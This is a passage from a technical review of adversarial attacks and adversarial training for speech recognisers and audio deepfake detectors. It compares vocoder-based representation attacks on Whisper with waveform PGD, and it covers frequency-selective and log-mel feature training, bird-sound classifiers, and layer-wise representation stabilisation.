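The training methods described so far mostly search for a small perturbation to add to the waveform, and most of the tests use the same kind of perturbation. A recogniser can pass these tests and still fail on audio that sounds unchanged but differs from the original by far more than the perturbation limit. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues attacked adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small with such audio. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether adversarial training on waveforms also protects against changes to learned representations.

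### An attack through a vocoder

The attack needs two networks besides the recogniser. A pretrained speech network turns a recording x into learned representations r(x), and a vocoder V turns representations back into sound. The search never edits the samples. It looks for a change η to the representations, with a norm of at most 10% of theirs, and gives the recogniser the audio that the vocoder produces:

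$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(r(x) + \eta\big), \qquad \|\eta\| \le 0.1\,\|r(x)\|$$

The vocoder is differentiable, so the search can follow the gradient of Whisper's loss back to η. It takes 50 steps per recording, the same number as the PGD attack it is compared with. The search also penalises poor sound quality, such as abrupt changes from one moment to the next. Removing these penalties lowered both the sound quality and the error rate. Liao and colleagues think the penalties steer the search towards representations that the vocoder can turn into natural speech.

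Both attacks used only the undefended Whisper-small to prepare their audio. Liao and colleagues then gave the same audio to an adversarially trained version. The table shows the WER in percent on LibriSpeech recordings.

| Attack | Undefended model | After adversarial training on waveforms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the waveform | 61.06 | 8.69 |
| Change to learned representations | 75.43 | 71.26 |

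Adversarial training removed about 95% of the increase in WER that PGD caused, but only about 7% of the increase that the representation attack caused. Each increase is measured from the model's own WER on clean speech.

Passing speech through a vocoder might confuse a recogniser even without an attack. To check this, Liao and colleagues ran the same procedure without the term that raises the transcription loss. The word error rate was only 6.6%, so nearly all the errors in the full attack come from the adversarial search, not the vocoder.

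The attack also worked on recognisers that were not used to prepare it, including other sizes of Whisper and CTC models built on self-supervised speech networks, which have a different structure. Liao and colleagues report that its WER was 26.6 points higher than the best earlier attack's on unseen recognisers, and 36.2 points higher against several kinds of adversarial training. The second margin is much smaller than the 62.6 points between the two attacks in the table, so PGD was probably not the strongest earlier attack against the defended models. Another attack in the comparison places a 0.64-second sound before the speech, which training on small perturbations of the recording itself also does not cover.

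Liao and colleagues also wanted to get past defences that clean the audio before recognition. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) presents one such defence, AudioPure, which uses a network trained to remove noise. Its tests used perturbations limited by their norm, as waveform training does. A vocoder generates a new recording, so there is no separate layer of added noise for such a network to remove.

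### Whether the comparison is fair

Because the two budgets can't be compared directly, Liao and colleagues matched the attacks on three automatic speech-quality scores, with a minimum of 2.5 on each.

| Audio | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 3.07 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| PGD on the waveform | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| Change to learned representations | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |

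The representation attack caused more errors than PGD and still scored better on all three measures of sound quality, so a lenient quality threshold doesn't explain its success. But the threshold might have allowed a stronger PGD attack, because PGD's scores were still above it at 0.02 per sample, the largest limit that Liao and colleagues tried. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, that limit already allows an SNR as low as 8 dB.

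A bigger worry is that all three scores rate a clip without comparing it with the original. If the altered representations made the vocoder clearly produce a different word, the clip would score well. But Whisper's transcription of the new word would be correct, so the attack would have changed the speech instead of causing a transcription error.

Human transcripts mostly rule this out. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked audio with a WER of 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for Whisper-small. They also judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked clips to be indistinguishable, and noticed no distortion in 92% of the attacked clips they heard alone. Ten listeners are too few to establish that the attack is inaudible, but the min-max objective requires only that the words stay the same. The transcripts are fairly strong evidence that they do, because the gap between 5% and 75% is far too large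 to come from a few careless or unusually attentive listeners.

The loudspeaker trial described earlier shows that the attack can work even when the model does not receive the exact sample values, although the trial's 100 sentences came from only three speakers.

### How robust the defended model really is

Waveform training may be less effective than the 8.69% figure suggests, because Liao and colleagues prepared the PGD perturbations on the undefended model and never searched for ones that would fool the defended model.

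Nafez and colleagues trained a Polish Whisper-medium on perturbations from the public model only. Its WER was 22.4% under attacks prepared on the public model, but 65.8% under attacks prepared on the trained model. After standard adversarial fine-tuning, the two figures were 44.0% and 57.0%. Both attacks had the same 27 dB limit, so the differences in WER between them come entirely from which model the attacker used to prepare them.

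An attack can fail to transfer even to a model with no defence. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) prepared waveform attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, then tested the audio on an undefended Whisper-small. Across four attack methods and 12 configurations, the WER stayed within about 1.5 points of the roughly 4% measured on clean audio. Testing with only those attacks would make the undefended model look almost perfectly robust.

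An attacker with the defended model's weights could search for a representation attack on that model directly, and would probably do at least as well as 71.26%. That figure is therefore closer to a minimum for the damage, as is the 8.69% for waveform attacks, which could turn out to be much worse.

It is therefore still unclear whether the representation attack succeeds because its audio lies outside the perturbation set used in training or because perturbations inside that set can still fool the model. If the model is still vulnerable inside the set, the attack's main advantage may be that it transfers better, which was one of its design goals. Running PGD on the defended model would help settle this. A WER near 10% would suggest that training had made the model robust to small waveform perturbations, and one near 60% would mean that it had not.

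Results from Nafez and colleagues suggest that the limit on a perturbation's size matters more than which part of the model the attack targets. One of their test attacks pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value, using an ordinary waveform perturbation at 27 dB. Averaged over three models and two languages, the fully defended models had a WER of 23.4% under this attack and 24.0% under the usual attack on the transcript, so targeting the internal representations did no more damage at the same waveform limit. The comparison is confounded because the training penalized exactly this kind of shift in the encoder's output.

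### Could a larger waveform budget cover rebuilt audio?

If rebuilt audio falls outside the training set S, enlarging S might solve the problem, depending on how much a vocoder's output differs from the original, sample by sample.

*OLIVE* (2026), which studies how well speech representations preserve sound, measured this distance without any attack. It rebuilt LibriSpeech recordings from early-layer features of several speech networks, using a HiFi-GAN vocoder for each network. Speech rebuilt from WavLM features had an average SNR of −1.31 dB but still sounded reasonably natural, with a UTMOS score of 3.68 against 4.09 for the originals. Liao and colleagues used similar components, so their audio probably differs from the originals by a comparable amount.

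An SNR of −1.31 dB means that the difference between the two recordings has more energy than the speech itself. The norm of the difference is 116% of the recording's, about 37 times the limit at 30 dB. Most of this difference is harmless. *VoiceFixer* (2021), a system that restores damaged speech, notes that a vocoder's output does not line up exactly with the target sample by sample. The effect is like shifting a recording by a few milliseconds.

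A waveform set large enough to include this audio would also include recordings with the wrong words. Silence is the simplest case. Subtracting the whole recording from itself gives a perturbation with an SNR of exactly 0 dB, which is within the enlarged limit. The set would even contain other sentences. Suppose an attacker removes the recording x and replaces it with an unrelated recording z, scaled to have a fraction c of the original's norm. Unrelated waveforms have almost no correlation, so the size of the perturbation is

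$$\frac{\|cz - x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \approx 1 + c^2$$

The limit at −1.31 dB allows this ratio to reach 1.35, so c can be as large as 0.59. The inner maximisation could then replace "turn the lights off" with "turn the lights on" in a different voice, at 59% of the original amplitude. Training would still use the first transcript as the target, so no recogniser could meet the objective and remain useful.

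Training would become impractical long before this point. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, the enlarged limit corresponds to a perturbation with an RMS of 0.058, nearly ten times the largest per-sample limit Zheng and colleagues used. Their limit had already raised their small recogniser's clean WER to 58.17%. Large pretrained models tolerate more, but they can't recover words that the perturbation has erased.

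Better reconstruction reduces the distance but doesn't solve the problem. The closest match in *OLIVE* had an SNR of 4.69 dB and came from a speech network trained to preserve the waveform as well as predict speech content. At that SNR, the perturbation's norm is 58% of the recording's, which is still 18 times the limit at 30 dB. An attacker can also choose a vocoder that reconstructs the samples less faithfully, so a defence can't rely on the attacker using the most faithful one.

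A limit on log-mel features fits rebuilt audio better, but the usual budgets are still too small. In *OLIVE*, the log-mel spectrograms of the original and WavLM-based recordings differed by 0.47 on average. Kürzinger and colleagues allowed a change of at most 0.3 in each entry when they perturbed log-mel features. The comparison is rough because front ends scale their features differently, but an average above the maximum suggests that even unattacked vocoder speech would exceed their limit. Adding ordinary feature perturbations to training would not necessarily cover Liao and colleagues' attack.

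### Other attacks that cross between levels

Researchers had already moved perturbations from features to audio with a simpler method. In 2019, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked music-genre classifiers in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. Using 1,000 half-minute clips from ten genres, they trained one network on spectrograms and another on waveforms. They perturbed the spectrograms to make the first network misclassify them, rebuilt the audio using the phases of the original recordings, and fed the result to the second network.

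The waveform network was 78.29% accurate on audio rebuilt from unperturbed spectrograms, about the same as its 77.99% on the original files. On audio rebuilt from perturbed spectrograms, its accuracy fell to 27.91%. The search had not used this network, so the perturbation transferred both from one model to another and from features to waveform.

However, the perturbations were fairly loud. The single-step attack that produced the 27.91% had an average SNR of 14.6 dB. A repeated-step attack was quieter, at 20.2 dB, but did more damage to the spectrogram network. It left the waveform network with an accuracy of 33.35%. Loudness may therefore explain part of the effect, and a test with random noise of the same strength would have shown how much. Four listeners noticed differences in the clips, and most described them as slight background noise that didn't change the genre.

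Waveform training with a larger perturbation budget might defend against a spectrogram attack that reuses the original phases, but with a large loss of clean accuracy. It would not defend against vocoder speech. Reusing the phases keeps the rebuilt samples aligned with the recording, and without a perturbation the SNR was above 90 dB. At an SNR of 14.6 dB, the perturbation's norm is 19% of the recording's. Joshi and colleagues trained speaker recognisers at about this level, although clean accuracy fell to 70.9%.

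A neural audio codec compresses sound into learned vectors and decodes them back into audio, so an attacker can also perturb the vectors. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a network to do this in a single pass. The decoded audio made an undefended speaker-verification system accept one speaker as another chosen by the attacker in 99.80% of attempts, compared with 12.43% for PGD on the waveform.

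That comparison exaggerates the advantage of working with learned vectors. The PGD attack used a step size equal to its entire perturbation limit of 0.01, which is too coarse for fine adjustments. The slower Carlini-Wagner attack, which also perturbs the waveform, succeeded in 82.64% of attempts. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the attacks' success rates and speed but ran no listening test. If the decoded voice sounds like the chosen person, the attack is a voice imitation rather than an adversarial example. The results add evidence that attackers can search efficiently through learned representations, but they don't show whether training on waveforms would help.

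### Does training have to perturb both?

Waveform training leaves a large gap in robustness, which is the first reason to perturb both waveforms and acoustic features. After this training, the same model had a WER of 8.69% on one attack and 71.26% on another, though people could still understand the second. Enlarging the waveform limit can't close this gap without also allowing changes that turn the speech into silence or a different sentence. Even if a huge limit were acceptable, PGD would be unlikely to find natural-sounding speech among all the possible waveforms. Searching through a vocoder restricts the possibilities to speech, so the changes it tries preserve the sound of a voice.

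Experiments with images show a similar problem. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) trained networks against several kinds of attack, including ones that warp an image instead of adding noise. Robustness to one kind of attack did not always improve robustness to another and sometimes reduced it. A vocoder's small shifts in timing resemble warping more than added noise. The study also recommends testing each attack at many sizes, because results from a single size can be misleading about what transfers.

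One argument against perturbing acoustic features is that every attack in Liao and colleagues' experiment reaches Whisper as a waveform. The attacker changes the representations of a separate speech network, which Whisper never receives, so perturbing Whisper's own log-mel features or hidden layers would not reproduce the attack. Developers could instead add the vocoder's output to the training data as ordinary audio and leave the features unperturbed.

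Liao and colleagues' defended models had never trained on such audio, so their failure shows a gap in one choice of S, not a limit of waveform training. Training on waveforms can also protect more than the transcript. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* trains only on waveform perturbations at 30 dB, and reduces the movement of internal representations under attack by 80% to 86% in three speech networks. But it tests only attacks that make small changes to the waveform, so the steadier representations might not withstand vocoder speech.

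The literal claim that training must add perturbations to both samples and features therefore goes beyond the evidence. A narrower claim has much better support: S must include some changes that are large in the waveform but leave the words intact. How developers should generate those changes depends on which part of the vocoder's output does the damage. The total perturbation splits into two parts:

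$$x_{\text{adv}} - x = \underbrace{V(r(x)) - x}_{\text{rebuilding}} + \underbrace{V(r(x)+\eta) - V(r(x))}_{\text{attack}}$$

The attack part causes most of the undefended model's errors, while the rebuilding part causes few, even though it is very large by waveform standards. If the attack part is small sample by sample, a developer could rebuild each training recording once, without an attack, and run ordinary waveform PGD from there, because the existing limits would cover the attack part. If a slight change to the representations makes the vocoder shift many waves out of phase, the attack part will also be large, and the training search would have to run through the vocoder. Liao and colleagues needed about ten seconds per recording to prepare one such attack.

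## Training on perturbed acoustic features

Adversarial training can perturb the acoustic features that the front end computes from the waveform, instead of the waveform itself. The first speech recognisers trained on adversarial examples, in 2018, used perturbed features.

### One step on mel features

Sun and colleagues trained a network that read a patch of 11 frames by 40 mel bands and predicted which part of which speech sound it contained. Other software then assembled the predictions into words. Each round of training had three steps:

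1. Update the weights on a batch of unaltered patches.
2. Perturb every entry of each patch by ε = 0.3 with FGSM.
3. Update the weights again on the altered patches, with the original labels.

If the features are plain natural logarithms, adding 0.3 raises a band's energy by 35%, and subtracting 0.3 lowers it by 26%. Neighbouring patches overlap, but the method perturbs each one separately. A frame they share can therefore change differently in each, resulting in a set of patches that no single recording would produce.

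Sun and colleagues also combined the method with teacher-student training. They trained a teacher network on clean recordings and a student on noisy versions of the same sentences. The student's loss gave equal weight to the correct label and to the teacher's predictions for the clean version. The table shows WER in percent on the four parts of Aurora-4.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Different microphone | Both | Average |
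|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| Perturbed features | 3.51 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 9.49 |
| Teacher-student | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher-student with perturbed features | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |

The combination cut the average WER by 23% relative to ordinary training. Most of the gain came from the worst audio, while perturbed features made recognition of clean speech slightly worse. Six out of seven test recordings are noisy, so the average mostly reflects performance on noisy speech. The gain was smaller on CHiME-4, which was recorded partly in real buses, cafés and streets, where WER on the real recordings fell from 30.55% to 28.82%. These results measure robustness to noise and microphones, not to attacks.

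### MFCCs, log-mel values and magnitudes

The same three steps work for any acoustic feature, but a given ε means something different for each.

MFCCs come from the log-mel values by a cosine transform. Write ℓ for the log-mel values of one frame and D for the transform, scaled to preserve lengths and cut off after the first few coefficients. Then c = Dℓ, and the smallest change to the bands that has the same effect as adding δ to the coefficients is

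$$\Delta \ell = D^{\top}\delta$$

Each row of D is a cosine wave across the bands, so perturbing the MFCCs adds a smooth ripple to the whole spectrum. If a system keeps 13 coefficients from 80 bands and each changes by ε, the ripple has an RMS size of ε√(13/80), or about 0.4ε per band. A budget of 0.3 on MFCCs therefore allows a smaller change to the spectrum than the same budget on log-mel values.

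Spectrogram magnitudes are computed before the mel filters and logarithm are applied, so a fixed perturbation budget affects faint speech the most. They are also practical to perturb because the phases from the same transform can be used to turn the perturbed magnitudes back into sound.

Perturbing features saves little computation in the search, but a developer can compute the features once and store them. MFCCs are especially compact, at about 1,300 values per second of speech. However, a developer who trains on stored features can't add fresh noise or echo to the waveform in every pass, which many training recipes depend on.

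The model also omits some effects found in real audio, such as the large jumps that faint sounds cause in quiet bands and the linked changes in overlapping frames.

Some uses require converting perturbed features back to audio. A network such as wav2vec 2.0 or RawNet3 takes a waveform as input, so it can't train on a perturbed spectrogram until an inverse transform has turned it into a waveform. Testing whether a feature perturbation would work as a sound file also requires rebuilding the audio. The quality of the rebuilt audio depends on the feature. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* rebuilt audio from ordinary spectrograms but left mel spectrograms out of the waveform test because even unattacked clips were very noisy after reconstruction.

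### An early test against attacks

In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) tested training on perturbed features as a defence against attacks. They took six networks designed for images and trained them to recognise everyday sounds such as sirens, drills and barking dogs. The inputs were spectrograms computed with the Fourier transform or with wavelets, a related method, and were used with or without added features that describe harmony. The sounds came from two collections, one with 2,000 clips in 50 classes and the other with 8,732 clips in 10 classes.

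Training used single-step perturbations of these inputs. Recognition accuracy on clean sounds fell by 7% to 29%, depending on the network and the features. The researchers then ran six attacks on the spectrograms, with settings that had fooled the original networks more than 90% of the time. With the perturbation norm limited to 3, the attacks fooled the adversarially trained networks 49% to 59% of the time. Without that limit, they again succeeded more than 90% of the time, but needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times larger than those needed against the original networks.

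The defence therefore made attacks harder without stopping them, and it greatly reduced accuracy. This drop may be partly because the training loss gave no weight to clean examples. Sun and colleagues trained on both clean and adversarial examples and lost only 0.3 points on clean speech.

### Perturbing one frequency band

The clearest claim that perturbing features is better than perturbing waveforms comes from research on deepfakes. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained RawNet3 to tell real voices from synthetic ones. They filtered low frequencies out of test recordings and found that the detector relied heavily on high frequencies, which listeners barely notice and attackers can easily alter. Removing the high frequencies did not solve the problem, because the low ones alone did not contain enough information to train a good detector.

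Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), perturbs only the band from 4 to 8 kHz:

1. A short-time Fourier transform (STFT) turns the waveform into a magnitude and a phase for every frame and frequency.
2. A mask sets the perturbation to zero outside the chosen band. With a 400-sample transform at 16,000 samples per second, frequencies are 40 Hz apart, so 4 to 8 kHz corresponds to entries 100 to 200.
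3. The search adds the masked perturbation to the magnitudes and keeps the original phases.
4. The inverse transform turns the result into a waveform, which goes into the detector.
5. The search uses the gradient to update the perturbation with a step of 0.002 and a limit of 0.005, and does this twice.
6. The detector trains on the clean and the perturbed recording, with the perturbed loss counting for a tenth as much as the clean one.

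With X for the transform of the recording and M for the mask, steps 1 to 4 are

$$x' = \mathrm{ISTFT}\Big(\big(|X| + M\delta\big)\, e^{\,i\angle X}\Big)$$

(If a perturbation pushes a small magnitude below zero, the formula in effect reverses the phase at that entry, so the phases stay intact only where the magnitudes remain positive.)

F-SAT is a form of waveform training that searches over magnitudes instead of samples. The inverse transform always gives a real signal, and the detector receives that signal instead of a spectrogram, so it never trains on a spectrogram that no sound could produce. The extra transforms lengthen training, which took eight days, compared with four and a half for ordinary waveform training and two without adversarial training.

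The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected; 1 is perfect. All three versions used random augmentation (distortions such as noise, filtering and echo). "Distorted" is the score on 24 such distortions.

| Training | Clean | Distorted | Waveform attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 0.968 | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.613 |
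| With waveform adversarial training | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| With F-SAT | 0.974 | 0.885 | 0.910 | 0.924 |

On these figures, training on perturbed magnitudes makes the detector more robust to both kinds of attack without reducing clean performance, while training on perturbed waveform samples makes every result worse. But the waveform result is suspicious, because the detector became much easier to fool with the kind of attack it had trained on. Under that attack it recognised 87.1% of real voices and only 12.4% of fake ones, so it classified most of both as real. Waveform training gave large gains in the experiments by Pal and colleagues and by Nafez and colleagues, so a failed training run is a more likely explanation than a general weakness of the method.

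The settings suggest two possible reasons. To save time, Zhang and colleagues used only one or two search steps with a large budget, and models trained this way can learn to resist the short search without becoming robust. The budget may also have been too large. If waveform training used the same 0.005 as F-SAT, it allowed changes 50 times as large as the waveform test did. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, changing every sample by 0.005 gives an SNR of 20 dB, and noise at that level could mask the faint traces that distinguish a synthetic voice.

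Zhang and colleagues also varied the band that F-SAT perturbs.

| Band perturbed in training | Clean F1 | Waveform attack F1 | Frequency attack F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 kHz | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.862 |
| 2–8 kHz | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| 4–8 kHz | 0.974 | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| 6–8 kHz | 0.952 | 0.879 | 0.907 |

Two of these scores don't match the accuracies published beside them. The 6–8 kHz detector correctly classified 97.1% of clean real voices and 97.4% of clean fakes, which on a balanced test set gives an F1 of about 0.97, not the published 0.952. The accuracies for the 4–8 kHz detector under the waveform attack give about 0.89, not the published 0.910. With these corrections, 4–8 kHz is still the best choice under attack, but by a smaller margin, and the two narrowest bands are equally good on clean audio.

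In the full-band row, perturbing all frequencies reduced clean performance about as much as waveform training did, but the detector scored 0.877 under the waveform attack, compared with 0.211 after waveform training. Restricting the band therefore explains why F-SAT keeps its clean performance, but not why waveform training failed. That failure must come from searching over samples rather than magnitudes, or from the tuning.

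The test attacks were also very weak. They took two steps and had average SNRs of 58.4 dB on the waveform and 68.7 dB on the magnitudes. A perturbation at 58.4 dB has about 1/26 the amplitude of one at 30 dB, the limit in many of the waveform experiments. Two steps of 0.00004 from zero can't reach the waveform limit of 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks with five steps and the same limits. The table gives the percentage of real and fake voices that each detector classified correctly.

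| Attack | Augmentation alone, real / fake | With F-SAT, real / fake |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, 2 steps | 74.7 / 66.1 | 90.2 / 88.0 |
| Waveform, 5 steps | 34.4 / 42.4 | 66.7 / 80.9 |
| Magnitudes at 0–8 kHz, 5 steps | 7.5 / 14.9 | 63.8 / 69.4 |
| Magnitudes at 4–8 kHz, 5 steps | 35.4 / 36.3 | 96.2 / 93.4 |

F-SAT still helps a great deal, but the detector is close to its clean accuracy only when the attack stays in the band used for training. When the attack can change the samples freely, the detector misjudges about a third of real voices. Attacks prepared on a completely different detector hardly worked, with or without F-SAT.

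### Staying in the log-mel domain

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) builds a deepfake detector on Whisper, which reads log-mel features, and perturbs those features directly without converting them back to audio. This avoids the inverse transform and second feature extraction that F-SAT needs at every search step. The perturbation again covers 4 to 8 kHz, which is half of the recording's frequency range but only about 20 of the 80 mel bands, because the bands are wider at high frequencies. The search takes five steps of 0.002 within a limit of 0.01, and training weights the clean and perturbed losses equally.

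They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the detector wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects real voices. The test had more than 85,000 clips, with fakes from commercial voice generators that the detector had not trained on. The smaller of their two Whisper models had these error rates:

| Bands perturbed in training | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
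| 0–4 kHz | 1.28 |
| 0–8 kHz | 1.15 |
| 4–8 kHz | 0.91 |

The agreement with F-SAT on the best band is good evidence that high frequencies matter for detecting deepfakes, since the two detectors take different inputs. That doesn't show that they matter much for recognising words, which depends much more on lower frequencies. Even for detecting deepfakes, perturbing the whole log-mel spectrogram barely helped here.

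On audio with background noise and changes of speed and volume, perturbing the high band lowered the error rate from 3.57% to 2.44%. Cui and colleagues compare this with a detector trained on those same distortions, which had an error rate of 4.68%. That comparison resembles the failed waveform training in F-SAT. A detector that does worse on distortions after being trained on them was probably trained with badly chosen settings, so it is a poor baseline for the new method.

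### Bird sounds in unfamiliar places

Recognising birds by sound is a harder test of whether feature training helps on new kinds of recording. Models are trained on recordings made by pointing a microphone at one bird, but they are used on recordings from fixed sensors, which pick up wind, insects and several birds at once. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, using seven collections of sensor recordings from the Americas, Hawaii and Europe, with between 21 and 132 species in each.

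The experiments compared two networks with about 88 million parameters. ConvNeXt is a standard image network. AudioProtoPNet uses the same layers but classifies clips by comparing parts of the spectrogram with prototypes, which are typical patterns learned for each species. Both networks take log-mel spectrograms of five-second clips as input, and all perturbations were applied to those spectrograms.

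The inner search used a single step to look for the change that either raised the classification loss most (output-space training) or moved the network's internal representation furthest from its clean position (embedding-space training). The outer step then minimised the clean loss plus a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed clips. It also applied small worst-case changes to the weights, which were meant to help robustness carry over to new data.

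The perturbation limit in training was 0.1 on features divided by a standard deviation of about 13. If the features were in decibels, as that standard deviation suggests, each band's energy could rise by about 35%, the same as under Sun and colleagues' limit of 0.3.

For each species, the researchers ranked all clips by the model's confidence that they contained it, then scored how near the top the clips that did contain it came. They measured performance as the average of these scores over species, where 1 is perfect. Their robustness score compares this performance with and without an attack. It is 1 if the attack does no damage and 0.37 if it halves performance. The attacks took ten steps.

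| Network and training | Clean performance | Robustness, embedding attack at 0.05 | Robustness, output attack at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding-space | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt, output-space | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding-space | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output-space | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

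Adversarial training improved clean performance here by up to a relative 10.5%. The gain was largest on noisy Amazon recordings, where AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32, and almost zero on a collection where ordinary training already reached 0.68. Performance tended to improve more on collections that differed more from the training data (rank correlation 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training), but with only seven collections, neither correlation is firmly established.

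The perturbed features may not account for all of the gain from output-space training. On the validation recordings, this training raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to 0.53 at a budget of 0.001, which changes each band's energy by about 0.3%, and to 0.56 at the chosen budget of 0.1. AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.49 to 0.56 at the smaller budget and 0.59 at the larger one. Even tiny perturbations do some damage to an ordinary model, but the gain hardly depends on their size, which suggests that the weight changes or the consistency penalty produced much of it. Heinrich and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

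The training was a weak defence. Output attacks with a budget of 0.05, half that used in training, pushed every model's robustness score below 0.01, meaning that each model lost more than four-fifths of its performance. The likely cause is that training used a single-step search for perturbations. Pal and colleagues had seen the same collapse in a speaker recogniser trained on single-step attacks and then tested against multi-step ones.

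The test recordings help reconcile the loss of clean accuracy in the 2020 experiments with the gain in this one. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues tested on clips from the same collections as the training data, so there was little unfamiliar sound on which the models could improve. Sun and colleagues saw both effects in one model, which became less accurate on clean speech and more accurate on speech with noise and a different microphone.

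### When the protection covers waveform attacks

A waveform attack affects a model that reads log-mel features only by changing those features. If the change always stays within the feature budget ε, and the model is robust to every perturbation within that budget, the model is also robust to the attack. The first condition can be worked out exactly.

The energy E_b in a mel band is a weighted sum of squared Fourier magnitudes, so its square root obeys the same rule as a length: adding a perturbation can't change it by more than the perturbation's own length in that band. With r for the ratio of the two lengths,

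$$r = \sqrt{\frac{E_b(\delta)}{E_b(x)}} < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2\ln(1-r) \;\le\; \Delta \ln E_b \;\le\; 2\ln(1+r)$$

The change is therefore sure to stay within ±ε if

$$r \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon/2}$$

For ε = 0.3, r can be at most 0.139, so the perturbation must be at least 17 dB quieter than the speech in every band of every frame. For ε = 0.1, it must be at least 26 dB quieter.

An attack with an overall SNR of 30 dB usually breaks this condition in pauses and at high frequencies. Feature training should cover more attacks when the recordings have steady background noise, because fewer bands are quiet. It should also work better against attacks masked by loud sounds than against an even hiss of the same power. Both predictions follow from the formula, but none of these experiments tested them.

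The bird classifiers did not meet the second condition, that the model withstands the whole feature budget, even under attacks on the spectrogram itself. A waveform attack might do less damage to these classifiers because it has less freedom than a spectrogram attack, but Heinrich and colleagues tried only spectrogram attacks, as did Alfonso Sallo and colleagues.

F-SAT provides the only direct evidence of protection that carries over to waveform attacks. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that these attacks tend to put their energy at high frequencies, where F-SAT trains the detector. The five-step results partly support this, since accuracy under the waveform attack was far higher than with augmentation alone, but well below accuracy under attacks confined to the trained band. The perturbations were also much quieter than those in most waveform experiments, and the detector had trained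 on audio throughout. For speech recognisers that train only on altered log-mel values or MFCCs, protection against waveform attacks at ordinary budgets such as 30 dB remains unproven.

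## Training the model's internal representations to stay steady

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues attacked WavLM by searching for waveform perturbations that move its internal representations as far as possible. Training can use the same kind of search and adjust the network's weights to reduce the movement. Because the search perturbs the waveform, the network trains only against movements that real audio can cause. The method needs no labels, so a developer can make a network robust before choosing a task for it.

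The idea came from work on CLIP, an image network whose output vectors many other systems take as input. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP so that its output for an attacked image stayed close to the original network's output for the clean image. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, could then use the new network without retraining. On clean images, LLaVA's average score over four tests fell from 76.2 to 71.1, compared with a fall to 61.6 after adversarial training that used class labels. Under attack, its score rose from 2.3 to 33.2, compared with a rise to 28.3 with class labels.

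Speech researchers often take a pretrained network such as wav2vec 2.0, keep its weights fixed, and train a small classifier on a weighted mix of the outputs of all its layers, whereas CLIP's users need only its final output. The best mix depends on the task, so even if the final layer is steady, the classifier could still receive unsteady values from earlier layers.

### Steadying every layer

In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (October 2026), Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues therefore measure the movement of each layer ℓ separately:

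$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{T D\,\sigma_\ell^2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|h^\ell_t(x+\delta) - h^\ell_t(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here h is the layer's output, T is the number of time steps and D is the number of values at each step. The scale σ² is the average squared value in that layer of the original network, so a d of 0.01 means the attack changes the layer's values by about 10% of their typical size. Because σ comes from the original network and stays fixed, training can't lower d by increasing σ.

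To combine the layers into one number, they use a smooth maximum:

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\beta(d) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left[\frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e^{\beta d_\ell}\right]$$

L is the number of layers, and β, set to 30, controls how much weight goes to the layer that moves most. With two layers that move by 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 0.48, close to the larger value, and nearly all the gradient goes to the first layer. With movements of 0.02 and 0.01, the result is 0.015, the plain average, and the two layers share the gradient almost equally. Training therefore begins by correcting the least stable layers and treats all layers more evenly as their movements shrink.

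A second term, the anchor, compares the new network with the original one on clean speech, using the same distance averaged over the layers. With θ for the new weights and θ_b for the original ones, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{LSE}_\beta(d) + 0.2 \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\big\|h^\ell_\theta(x) - h^\ell_{\theta_b}(x)\big\|_2^2}{T D\,\sigma_\ell^2}\right]$$

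Nafez and colleagues use a latent regulariser with a similar anchor, but they apply it only to the encoder's output and add it to a transcription loss. Mousavi and colleagues use no transcription loss and train for three passes through 100 hours of unlabelled speech from Common Voice.

### Movement and margin

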